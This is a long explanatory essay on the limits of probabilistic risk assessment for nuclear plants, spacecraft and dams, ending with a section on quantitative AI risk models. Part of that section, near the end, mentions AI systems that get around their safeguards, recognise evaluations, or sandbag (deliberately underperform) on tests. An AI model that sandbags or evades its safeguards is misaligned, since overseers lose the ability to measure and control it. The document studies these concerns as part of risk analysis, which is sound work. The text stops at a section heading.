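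The map in force before the 2011 earthquake forecast the location correctly but underestimated the size. According to the National Research Council, it gave a 60 to 70% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.7 in that area within 20 years. The actual earthquake had about 90 times the seismic moment, the measure of fault movement on which modern magnitudes are based. The mapmakers had divided north-eastern Japan into five zones and had not considered that one earthquake could break through several of them.

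### How much of the risk comes from outside

*Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) estimates that outside causes make up 95% of reactor risk. It combines ETH Zurich's database of precursors with its own generic PRA models. The flood at the example plant also accounts for 95% of that plant's accidents, but only because of the frequency invented for the flood.

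Of the three major core damage accidents, only Fukushima began outside the plant. If the true share were 95%, the chance of at most one of the three starting that way would be less than 1%, so the estimate cannot be the share for past accidents. The figure is more plausible for modern plants, whose owners have fixed many internal weaknesses since Three Mile Island, or for total harm, most of which comes from a few extreme events. In either case, it depends heavily on how the models treat rare disasters, for which data are scarcest.

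Ayoub and Sornette also calculate that new designs focused on outside causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years worldwide. With 400 reactors, that is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. This is roughly a twelfth of the observed rate of level 7 accidents, but more than ten times Areva's core damage figure for the EPR.

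## Missing scenarios and errors in the analysis itself

The example plant's estimated accident frequency has risen from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ a year, mostly because the first calculation left out a flood. Leaving out a scenario can only lower the total, because no accident has a negative frequency, whereas an error in an included number can raise or lower it. For example, an analyst may give a generator a failure probability of 0.01 when the true figure is 0.005 or 0.02.

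Overestimates elsewhere in a PRA could make up for a missing scenario, but analysts tend to remove these overestimates as they refine the analysis. Siu and colleagues explain that analysts often start with pessimistic assumptions and then replace them with realistic ones in the scenarios that look important. This process draws attention to overestimates but not to missing scenarios. Research on fire safety cited by Rae and colleagues also found that some assumptions that look pessimistic are actually optimistic.

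Rae and colleagues point out that no test can show that a list of hazards is complete, but researchers can show that it is incomplete by finding a real hazard that is missing. Carter and Smith did this for several construction projects by comparing each project's hazard analysis with the hazards its authors could reasonably have foreseen from a large industry database. They found significant gaps.

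### Perrow's unforeseeable accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have accidents that nobody can foresee. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the two properties he blamed. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, which operators may not see or understand in time. Tight coupling means a change in one part quickly affects many others. Together they let small failures combine and spread before anyone can respond.

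Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. An event tree accounts for what a safeguard prevents, but analysts have to think of any accidents the safeguard could cause and add them separately.

Perrow's own examples give his theory mixed support. In *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, Perrow (2011) describes Three Mile Island as an accident in which small failures interacted in totally unexpected ways. But operators at Davis-Besse had faced the same stuck-valve problem and made the same mistake 18 months earlier. The essay treats Fukushima as a failure to plan for the worst case, and quotes a former director of the plant who said "there was no precedent". But three years before the disaster,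 TEPCO had calculated a flood almost as high as the one that occurred. Reviewers at Oroville had also listed the failure of the spillway chute and then dropped it.

These accidents were foreseeable only in the weak sense that somebody had described an important part of them beforehand. Investigators who know how an accident happened can pick out the one relevant warning from many that no accident followed. A PRA's total risk estimate omits a scenario whether analysts dismissed it or never imagined it.

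In his second 2011 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Perrow argued that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist because nobody can make them safe. However, an accident can be inevitable and still be very rare. Even a reactor with an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ a year would have an accident if it ran for long enough. Perrow's theory gives a reason to distrust very low estimates of accident rates for complex, tightly coupled systems, but it does not provide a way to calculate better ones.

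Dulac and colleagues accept the argument about extra safeguards but think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered no other remedy. Engineers can also use less hazardous materials, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Some protection also works without a complete list of causes. Designers can equip a ship with lifeboats without predicting every way it could sink.

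### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) that methods based on chains of failures have a limited ability to include software errors, complex human decisions and the gradual loss of safety margins. An organisation can become unsafe through many small changes without ever deciding to take a larger risk.

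Accidents can also happen when no component fails. Rae and colleagues cite Leveson's example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its sensors probably registered the jolt of the landing legs unfolding as contact with the ground, and the software then shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software both worked as specified. A fault tree that listed only broken sensors and engines would have missed this accident. John Thomas, in an MIT thesis, calls such events "component interaction accidents". The last step at Chernobyl was similar, because a flaw in the control rods' design, rather than a breakage, made them raise the reactor's power.

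In slides published by AVIATE (2024), a University of Illinois project, the presenter claims that every accident they had seen had a PRA showing that it could not happen. This cannot be true of all accidents, since NASA had no full PRA of the Shuttle before *Challenger*. Looking only at accidents is also a poor way to test PRAs, because it leaves out the systems that ran safely.

PRA specialists have replied that their method can include these accidents. In *From Our Readers*, a letter answering a critic, Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002) distinguish a system that does not run from one that runs without doing its job, such as an air conditioner that runs but does not cool the control room. They concede that most PRAs model only the first kind of failure. But many reactor PRAs also model how quickly safety systems respond, how steam can stop a pump from moving water, and whether a valve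 can close against the pressures of an accident.

In their letter, Vesely and colleagues show that a PRA can include such a scenario once somebody has thought of it. They are less convincing when they blame omissions on people who apply a PRA outside its assumptions. They argue that a PRA no longer applies if its assumptions become invalid, so the resulting error is not the fault of the method. But if every accident that broke an assumption were excluded for this reason, hardly any accident could count against a PRA. People living near a plant need to know how often accidents will happen, including those that begin when an assumption fails.

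### Whether another method finds more

Leveson developed an alternative called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every control action, the analyst asks whether omitting it, performing it, mistiming it or stopping it at the wrong moment could cause harm, and then looks for reasons that might happen.

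The *STPA Primer* claims that STPA finds all the causes that other techniques find, plus many more. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tested the method on a backup cooling system for spent fuel at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, which already had a PRA. STPA found all 40 component failure modes in the PRA and scenarios similar to its four operator errors. It also described the operator errors in more detail. The PRA, for instance, used a single probability for both failing to notice that the system was needed and failing to operate it.

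Koivisto nevertheless concluded that STPA seemed to offer "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". The test supports the claim that STPA can match older methods, but not that it finds many important extra scenarios. The cooling system was also an easy case for the older methods. It had hand-operated valves and no automatic control, so there was little chance of finding the software errors that STPA was designed to catch.

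A longer list of scenarios would not by itself correct a PRA's total. STPA has no built-in way to rank its scenarios and gives no probabilities, so analysts would still have to estimate how often each new scenario happens. Many of the new scenarios involve software or decisions for which analysts have little data.

### Why published ranges are too narrow

The range that analysts publish with an estimate usually covers uncertainty about the inputs but not about the model or missing scenarios. In most of the full reactor PRAs of the 1980s that Siu and colleagues collected, the 95th percentile of the core damage frequency was at least about ten times the 5th.

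Suppose an analyst had left the flood out of the example plant's assessment and got a mean of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ accidents a year. If the distribution were lognormal and the 95th percentile were ten times the 5th, the published range would run from 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Including the flood raises the mean to 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, eight times the top of that range. More data on generators would have narrowed the range without bringing it closer to the true frequency.

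Uncertainty about the model is easier to quantify than uncertainty about missing scenarios. If the model and the inputs would each produce a tenfold range of uncertainty on their own, and the two are independent, the combined range spans a factor of about 26. But the American PRA standard requires analysts only to describe model uncertainty, not to quantify it. The NRC's 1990 study of five plants reported separate results for two competing sets of earthquake hazard curves instead of combining them.

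Even in physics, experts have given ranges that were far too narrow because their model was wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age as 20 to 40 million years from the way it loses heat. The true age is more than 100 times the top of that range. Kelvin did not know about radioactivity, so more careful inputs could not have corrected his estimate. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium in the bomb.

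These cases are famous because the experts were wrong, so they do not show how often experts are overconfident. Cost estimates give broader evidence. Benjamin and colleagues report that the costs of Apollo, the Shuttle, and the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes grew by factors of 3 to 4.6 after adjusting for inflation. They chose these four programmes as examples of large overruns, but also cite a study of 34 NASA missions which found that planners underestimated costs whatever the size of the project. Planners had not become better at setting reserves over the previous 20 years.

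Cost estimates are not probabilities, and planners may want to keep them low to win funding, though safety analysts can face similar pressure. The Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study complained of "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters". Cost planners did not improve even though they found out within years that they were wrong. Analysts who estimate accidents expected once in 10,000 years get far less correction.

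### Allowing for a flawed analysis

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg proposed a way to include the chance that an analysis is wrong. A report that gives an accident a probability of one in a billion has really given the probability *if its own argument is sound*. The full probability is

P(accident) = P(accident | sound analysis) × P(sound) + P(accident | flawed analysis) × P(flawed)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the one-in-a-billion argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the accident would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it did. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is about 1,000 times the published figure.

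The same formula works for the average accident rate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the example plant's PRA has a serious flaw, in which case the true accident rate is 10⁻² a year. The corrected rate is then 0.99 × 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻², or about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The table applies the same two assumptions to other estimates.

| Published estimate | Accidents per year | Corrected rate | Corrected ÷ published |
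|---|---|---|---|
| An older, riskier plant | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 |
| Example plant with the flood | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 |
| Example plant without the flood | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 |
| Areva's estimate for the EPR | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 140 |

The correction barely changes the estimate for the riskiest plant, but it keeps every estimate from falling below 10⁻⁴, however safe the design looks on paper. To support a lower figure, the owner would have to show that the analysis was more reliable. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same argument about a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The exact figure is irrelevant because any realistic chance of an error in the physics would be vastly larger.

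A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than the estimate, but Ord and colleagues argue that an estimate already close to zero has far more room above it than below. If a flaw in the example plant's PRA meant that the true rate was zero, the 1% chance of that flaw would lower the estimate by only 1%, whereas the chance of a flaw that hides a high rate nearly doubles the estimate.

### Choosing the unknown terms

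Nobody knows the chance that a given PRA is seriously flawed, but error rates in other work give some idea. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. This is probably a lower limit for serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. Audits found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets.

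Those figures measure different things. A PRA with 1,000 calculations, each with a 0.1% chance of a mistake, has a 63% chance of containing at least one, but most mistakes would barely change the total. The spreadsheet figure has the same problem. Only flaws that hide a much higher accident rate matter for the formula. One of the six ASSURANCE teams apparently left the exposure time out of a calculation, which was a serious error, but it raised the team's result several hundredfold and so overstated the risk.

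Ord and colleagues suggest estimating separately the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model applies it adequately and that the arithmetic is correct. If these chances were, for illustration, 99.9%, 98% and 99%, the chance that all three hold would be 96.9%, leaving a 3.1% chance of a flaw. In a reactor PRA, the model is likely to be the weakest of the three, because it includes the list of scenarios. Arithmetic errors can also be serious. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team had used metric units and another imperial ones.

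The accident rate under a flawed analysis is even harder to estimate, because finding a flaw does not mean the danger is real. Before an American particle collider opened, physicists calculated that its chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. After it had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival, which anyone alive to observe it would see however high the risk was. Their corrected limit for disasters of this kind was 10⁻¹², lower than the original.

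For reactors, adding the same 10⁻⁴ to the American PRA average of 5 × 10⁻⁵ gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or 3.1 accidents over the world's 21,000 reactor-years. There have been three. The match does not confirm the two assumptions, because a 10% chance of a flaw that hides a rate of 10⁻³ would fit equally well. Chance or less safe plants outside the United States might also explain the record. But the record does limit the product of the two terms, which is how much flaws add to the rate on average. The underlying rate is unlikely to exceed 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, so flaws probably add no more than about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

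A single plant's history provides much less evidence. Even if the example plant's PRA were flawed and its true accident rate were 10⁻² a year, it would have a 67% chance of running for 40 years without an accident. Such a record would therefore lower the probability of a flaw only from 1% to about 0.7%. An accident next year would raise it from 1% to 49%.

A second analysis, done separately, can reduce the chance of error. If two analyses each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw and their errors are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But analysts share data, training and methods, much as backup generators share designs and fuel. If 10% of serious flaws had a shared cause, the beta-factor formula would put the chance that both analyses are flawed at about 1 in 900. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team estimate the risk, another argue that the danger is real,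 and each criticise the other's work.

### NASA's proposed margins

NASA engineers usually keep a reserve of money, time and weight in case their plans prove optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues proposed doing the same for risk. Their margin ratio is the risk from unknown and underappreciated causes divided by the risk calculated in the PRA. A ratio of 4 means the total risk is five times the calculated risk. To meet NASA's limit of 1 in 270 per flight for commercial crews, the calculated risk would then have to be 1 in 1,350 or less.

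Benjamin and colleagues based the ratios mainly on the histories of the Shuttle and launch vehicles, where total risk had started at 1 to 10 times the known risk, and found similar factors elsewhere. The reactor record suggested that total risk was 4 to 10 times the 1975 estimate. Early data on aircraft and electrical equipment showed that some devices failed 12 times as often when new as when mature. Benjamin and colleagues attributed a factor of two to better technology, which left a factor of six for unknown and underappreciated causes. The same calculation for US Army equipment gave a factor of three. They also noted that one method for estimating human error multiplies the chance of a mistake by five when people are constantly short of time.

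| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that its risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, open management, familiar technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management | Atlas, first 75 flights |
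| About 2 | Heavy time pressure and new technology or tight coupling, but safety first and open management | Shuttle, if it had had the post-*Columbia* improvements from the start |
| About 4 | Heavy time pressure, new technology or tight coupling, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz, first 75 flights |

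The warning signs come from research on why organisations have accidents, including Perrow's work on complexity and coupling. They also include scaling a design beyond what engineers understand and dividing work among suppliers without enough oversight. Benjamin and colleagues single out pressure to meet overly optimistic budgets and schedules.

On the fitted curve, total risk halves about every 40 flights and falls to roughly a tenth of its starting value after 125, which is just enough to remove the largest excess in the table. But a flight has no obvious equivalent in other industries. If a reactor-year counted as one flight, American reactors would have passed 125 long before Three Mile Island and received no margin.

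Benjamin and colleagues say that the ratios are not prescriptive and that most of their data come from spaceflight. The ratios rest on four vehicles, too few to separate the effects of time pressure, management and technology. Someone also has to judge how heavy the pressure is, and the people who built the table already knew how each vehicle had performed. The basis for the second row is unclear, because their own analysis of Delta found no excess over the known risk. The factor of five for lack of time is weaker evidence still, because it is an input to a method for estimating human error rather than a measured gap between a PRA and an accident record.

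Using no margin for a new system is also a judgement, and the launch record gives little support for it. It is harder to decide whether to multiply an estimate or add to it. Benjamin and colleagues favour multiplying because repairs often reduce known and unknown risks together. After *Columbia*, for example, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections also revealed damage from tiny meteoroids. But making a plant's generators more reliable does not reduce the chance of a flood that the analysis missed. Multiplying the example plant's estimate without the flood by five gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, still only a quarter of the figure with the flood included.

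The NASA method partly guards against this error by requiring a full PRA whose result is consistent with the results for similar systems with long operating records. A rocket with a calculated risk of 1 in 100 may meet that condition, but a new reactor with a claimed rate of 10⁻⁷ a year does not, because no similar reactor has a long enough record for comparison.

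## What the record implies for quantitative AI risk models

Researchers have begun adapting PRA to general-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. They want to estimate how much harm these systems could do, for example by helping criminals break into computers or by escaping human control. Reactor analysts can check their estimates against 21,000 reactor-years of operation and three major accidents, but AI analysts have no comparable record, and the disasters that worry them most have not happened. The errors analysts made with reactors, spacecraft, dams and chemical plants are therefore a useful guide to where AI estimates may go wrong.

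In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call such a calculation a "risk model" to distinguish it from the AI model it concerns. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

### How analysts produce the numbers

The research organisation SaferAI has published a six-step method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick a measure of AI ability, estimate how that ability changes each factor, and combine the results. For deliberate misuse, the calculation is

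expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm triples to $30 million. On a logarithmic scale, the extra attempts account for 63% of that rise and the higher success rate for 37%.

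SaferAI tested the method on nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). It measured AI ability with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. The table shows where each input came from.

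| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attackers, attempts, success and damage without AI | Crime statistics, case studies and security firms' reports, checked by an expert |
| Ability of the AI system | Measured on a benchmark |
| Effect of that ability on each factor | Judgement of nine human experts for one scenario, and of a language model playing five experts for the other eight |
| Chance that the AI system's safeguards stop the attacker | Left out; the attacker has full access |
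| Defenders' response to AI | Left out |

The third input connects the benchmark to the real world, and it comes entirely from judgement. The human experts considered ransomware attacks on small companies and estimated the value of each factor if an AI system could solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert made 50 estimates, gave a range for each one, and revised them after a discussion. SaferAI then simulated the total many times, using only one expert's values in each run.

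In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, and in the other two it was lower. The language model's explanation for the lower estimates was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers an average even if the most likely value stays the same, so part of the apparent fall in risk may have come from the shape of the ranges.

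For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI compared human experts with experts simulated by a language model. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the model's figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 1/37 as large. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

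A second approach uses broad bands instead of exact figures. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to trace how a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools could lead to harm. The assessors break a scenario's probability into parts, such as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

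Assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, and choose one of six severity levels. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors can use measurements where they exist. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure would inform one step. For new kinds of harm, assessors rely mostly on judgement.

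Bayesian networks are a third approach, although SaferAI also uses one to combine its factors. Each node is a variable, and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probability of another. For example, an AI system's skill at writing malware might affect the chance that an attack escapes detection, which affects the damage. When new evidence changes one node, software updates the rest.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to set limits on risk. Many AI companies now use yes-or-no thresholds based on what a model can do. Magic, for example, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack. With a network, a company could instead delay a release if the probability of a given amount of damage exceeded a set limit.

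The paper suggests treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small data set whose size depends on the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 20%, and analysts give this the weight of ten observations. If 15 of 30 real attempts then succeed, the updated rate is (2 + 15)/(10 + 30), or 43%. If the expert had been more confident and analysts had given the estimate the weight of 100 observations, the updated rate would be only 27%. Overconfidence would therefore slow the correction of experts' mistakes. In SaferAI's study, some experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, but others hardly widened theirs.

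### What the rules ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate "systemic" risks and, under Measure 3.3, to model them. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the "state of the art" methods it calls for, and that researchers haven't agreed on what they are. Two developers could use very different calculations and both say they had followed the code.

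California law requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. SaferAI's main result is the expected harm per year, which does not directly show how likely such a catastrophe is. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean a thousand $1 million attacks or a 1% chance of a single $100 billion attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that extreme losses need separate modelling, because experts find them hard to include in an average.

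### Five uncertain steps

Suppose an attack has five steps, and each succeeds with probability 0.2 if the earlier ones have. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100. If one analyst overestimates the probability of every step by a factor of two and another underestimates it by the same factor, they will get about 0.01 and 0.00001 for the whole attack. Each estimate is off by a factor of 32, and the two differ by a factor of 1,024.

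Errors in different directions partly cancel. The table assumes that each step is equally likely to be doubled or halved, independently of the others.

| Directions of the five errors | Error in the product | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three one way, two the other | Factor of 2 | 63% |
| Four one way, one the other | Factor of 8 | 31% |
| All the same way | Factor of 32 | 6% |

The largest error would be much more common if one cause affected every estimate. An expert who overrates AI will probably overrate it at each step. SaferAI preserves this pattern in its simulations by using one expert's values at a time, but that doesn't help if all the experts err in the same direction.

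Dividing the attack into more steps can make the estimate more or less accurate. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a benchmark. But if each step is wrong by a factor of two, going from five steps to ten raises the largest possible error from a factor of 32 to a factor of 1,024. To keep it at 32, the analyst would have to judge each of the ten steps to within a factor of 1.4. Detailed models also leave out routes that an expert judging the whole attack might have considered, as Murray and colleagues note in their method paper.

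Using probability bands avoids the appearance of precision but doesn't remove the uncertainty. If analysts know each of five probabilities only to within a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere in a 100,000-fold range.

### Safeguards with a shared weakness

AI developers often rely on several safeguards against misuse, such as training a system to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and monitoring its users. If each of these three safeguards fails against 10% of attempts, and they fail independently, all three fail once in 1,000 attempts.

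Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures happen because the attacker used a trick that defeats all three. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but all three fail together in about 5% of attempts, 50 times as often as before. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. The beta factor accounts for the same problem in backup generators. As with generators, a developer can reduce the problem by choosing safeguards that work differently.

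Shared causes can also raise an attacker's chance of completing every step. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be weak, with a 5% chance of success at each of five steps, or strong, with a 35% chance. The average chance of success at each step is 20%, but the average chance of completing all five is 0.26%, about eight times the 0.032% calculated by treating the steps as independent.

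SaferAI reduces this error by estimating each step conditional on a given benchmark score and on success at the previous step. It does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. Modelling all such links is difficult because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45.

### Which engineering errors carry over

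Component failure rates were among the best inputs to reactor PRAs. AI risk models have no equivalent because, as Wisakanto and colleagues explain, analysts cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. The nearest substitute is how often attackers succeed at each step of an attack. But attackers publish little about their failures, and companies often keep successful attacks secret to protect their reputations.

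Researchers can fill some of these gaps with uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with AI and others without it. A study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 in each. The method therefore works best for steps that often succeed. Researchers also cannot ethically or practically reproduce some attacks.

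The problem of shared causes is worse for AI than for reactors. Two generators of the same design differ slightly in age and wear, but copies of an AI system can contain exactly the same flaw. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a diagnostic system, and each has a 1% chance a year of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, about ten hospitals will have one each year. If all the hospitals use the same model and the fault is in that model, all 1,000 will have it in one year out of 100, and none will in the other 99. The average is the same, but 1,000 faults in one year can overwhelm the people who have to respond. However, a developer who finds the flaw can correct it in every copy.

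Human overseers are likely to fail as the control room crews at Halden did, when the signs in front of them are misleading. An AI system's mistakes can look like correct answers. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of obvious errors and 40% of hidden ones. In a test where 90% of the errors are obvious, they would miss about 10% of the total. If 80% of the errors in real use are hidden, they would miss about half. Developers could measure these catch rates by planting both kinds of error in work that reviewers believe to be genuine.

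Outside conditions also change faster than they do for a power plant. The tsunami hazard at Fukushima was much the same in 1970 as in 2011, and TEPCO's mistake was to underestimate it. In cybercrime, the hazard itself changes. One example from the cyber study is Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them but now increasingly just steals them. Ransom payments also vary widely from year to year, and data more than a year old may be out of date.

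Missing scenarios are the hardest of these errors to correct. SaferAI chose nine scenarios from the 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack that its categories allow. Many of the others are implausible or similar to one another, but SaferAI favoured attacks that had happened before. Within each scenario, it also set the chance of success by unmodelled routes to zero. If, for example, the modelled routes succeed with probability 10⁻⁵ and the others with 10⁻⁴, the estimate is too low by a factor of 11. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may give only a lower limit on the risk.

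Wisakanto's method is a more systematic way to look for omissions. Assessors go through a list of a system's abilities, knowledge, connections and possible effects on society, and ask how each could cause harm through both success and failure. But the final report card gives the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding their risks, as a reactor PRA would. If 100 separate scenarios each had a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the same severity, the chance of at least one would be about 1%, while the highest single figure would still be 10⁻⁴.

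The method also has a bias in the other direction, because it keeps the highest well-supported estimate when assessors still disagree after discussion. If five assessors were independent and each equally likely to be too high or too low, the highest estimate would be too high 97% of the time. Keeping it may be a sensible precaution, but the result is no longer a best estimate, and nobody can say whether the upward bias makes up for the missing sum.

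### What reactors lack

Attackers, unlike failing pumps, look for the weakest safeguard. Suppose an attacker has three possible routes, with success rates of 1%, 5% and 20%. A risk model that assumes the attacker picks at random puts the chance of success at 8.7%, but an attacker who knows the rates will choose the 20% route. If a defender closes that route, the model predicts a fall to 3%, but the attacker will switch to the 5% route. The model therefore underestimates the risk both before and after the route is closed. Defenders also adapt, so a model that ignores their responses can overestimate the risk.

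In scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the system may be trying to get around its safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing this risk to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Reactor PRAs offer little guidance on this because even the worst operator errors they include are mistakes, not attempts to defeat the plant's safeguards.

AI systems also change too quickly to build up a long record, so a risk model may need replacing before anyone can test it. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. By October 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55%, and newer systems have since overtaken it. Suppose ten successive systems are each used for six months without a disaster. Even if they all had the same risk, those five years would show only that the rate is below 0.6 disasters a year, at 95% confidence.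 If each system is more capable than the last, the early years are weak evidence of the latest one's risk.

Finally, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Workshop participants worried that systems might recognise an evaluation, and SaferAI considers the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a system deliberately performs below its ability. Pump tests can also be unrepresentative, but not because the pump detects the test.

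Suppose analysts estimate from tests that an AI system gives an attacker a 1% chance of success, but there is a 10% chance that the tests missed the system's real ability and the true figure is 50%. The overall chance is then 5.9%, almost six times the estimate. The same mistake would affect every scenario that used those tests. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a failure to outweigh every other input once it is included, but so far they have assumed that the tests are accurate.

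### The argument over precision

Supporters of quantitative models argue that numbers show exactly where experts disagree. Two people can both say that AI gives criminals "significant" help and mean very different things. SaferAI's comparison supports this argument. Human and simulated experts largely agreed about the chance of completing each step but disagreed about how many attacks there would be and how much damage they would do. A verbal assessment could easily have hidden where they disagreed.

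Supporters also argue that numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, analysts have good reason to re-examine it. SaferAI's estimates are harder to test this way because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI system and that defenders do not respond, so modelers can blame a failed prediction on either assumption. PRA specialists have defended reactor and spacecraft models similarly, by excluding accidents that broke a model's assumptions. Analysts could avoid this problem by stating beforehand which results would count against the model and measuring whether its assumptions held.

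Critics reply that exact figures imply knowledge nobody has. Some workshop participants thought that adding detail to a risk model could give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. The engineering record supports this concern for estimates of total risk. Teams analysing the same ammonia plant estimated frequencies that differed by factors of thousands, even though they had far better data on pipes and tanks than anyone has on AI-assisted attacks.

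The critics' argument is weaker when the numbers are used only to compare options. Jackson and colleagues note that two models could give different estimates of annual damage but still rank the same safeguard as the most useful. As with reactor PRAs, errors common to both options cancel. The ranking can still be wrong if the model omits how attackers would respond or treats similar safeguards as independent.

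Some developers use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Murray and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include them in their safety policies. A safety case doesn't need a probability for every accident, but small doubts about its claims add up, as they do in a long chain of steps. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 82%. For 99% confidence in the conclusion, each claim would have to be 99.95% likely to be true.

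Jackson and colleagues regard safety cases and risk models as complementary. A risk model can supply estimates for a safety case, which can include the reasons to trust the model's assumptions. Neither adds much confidence if both rely on the same unrepresentative test of the AI system.

### Tests that are possible now

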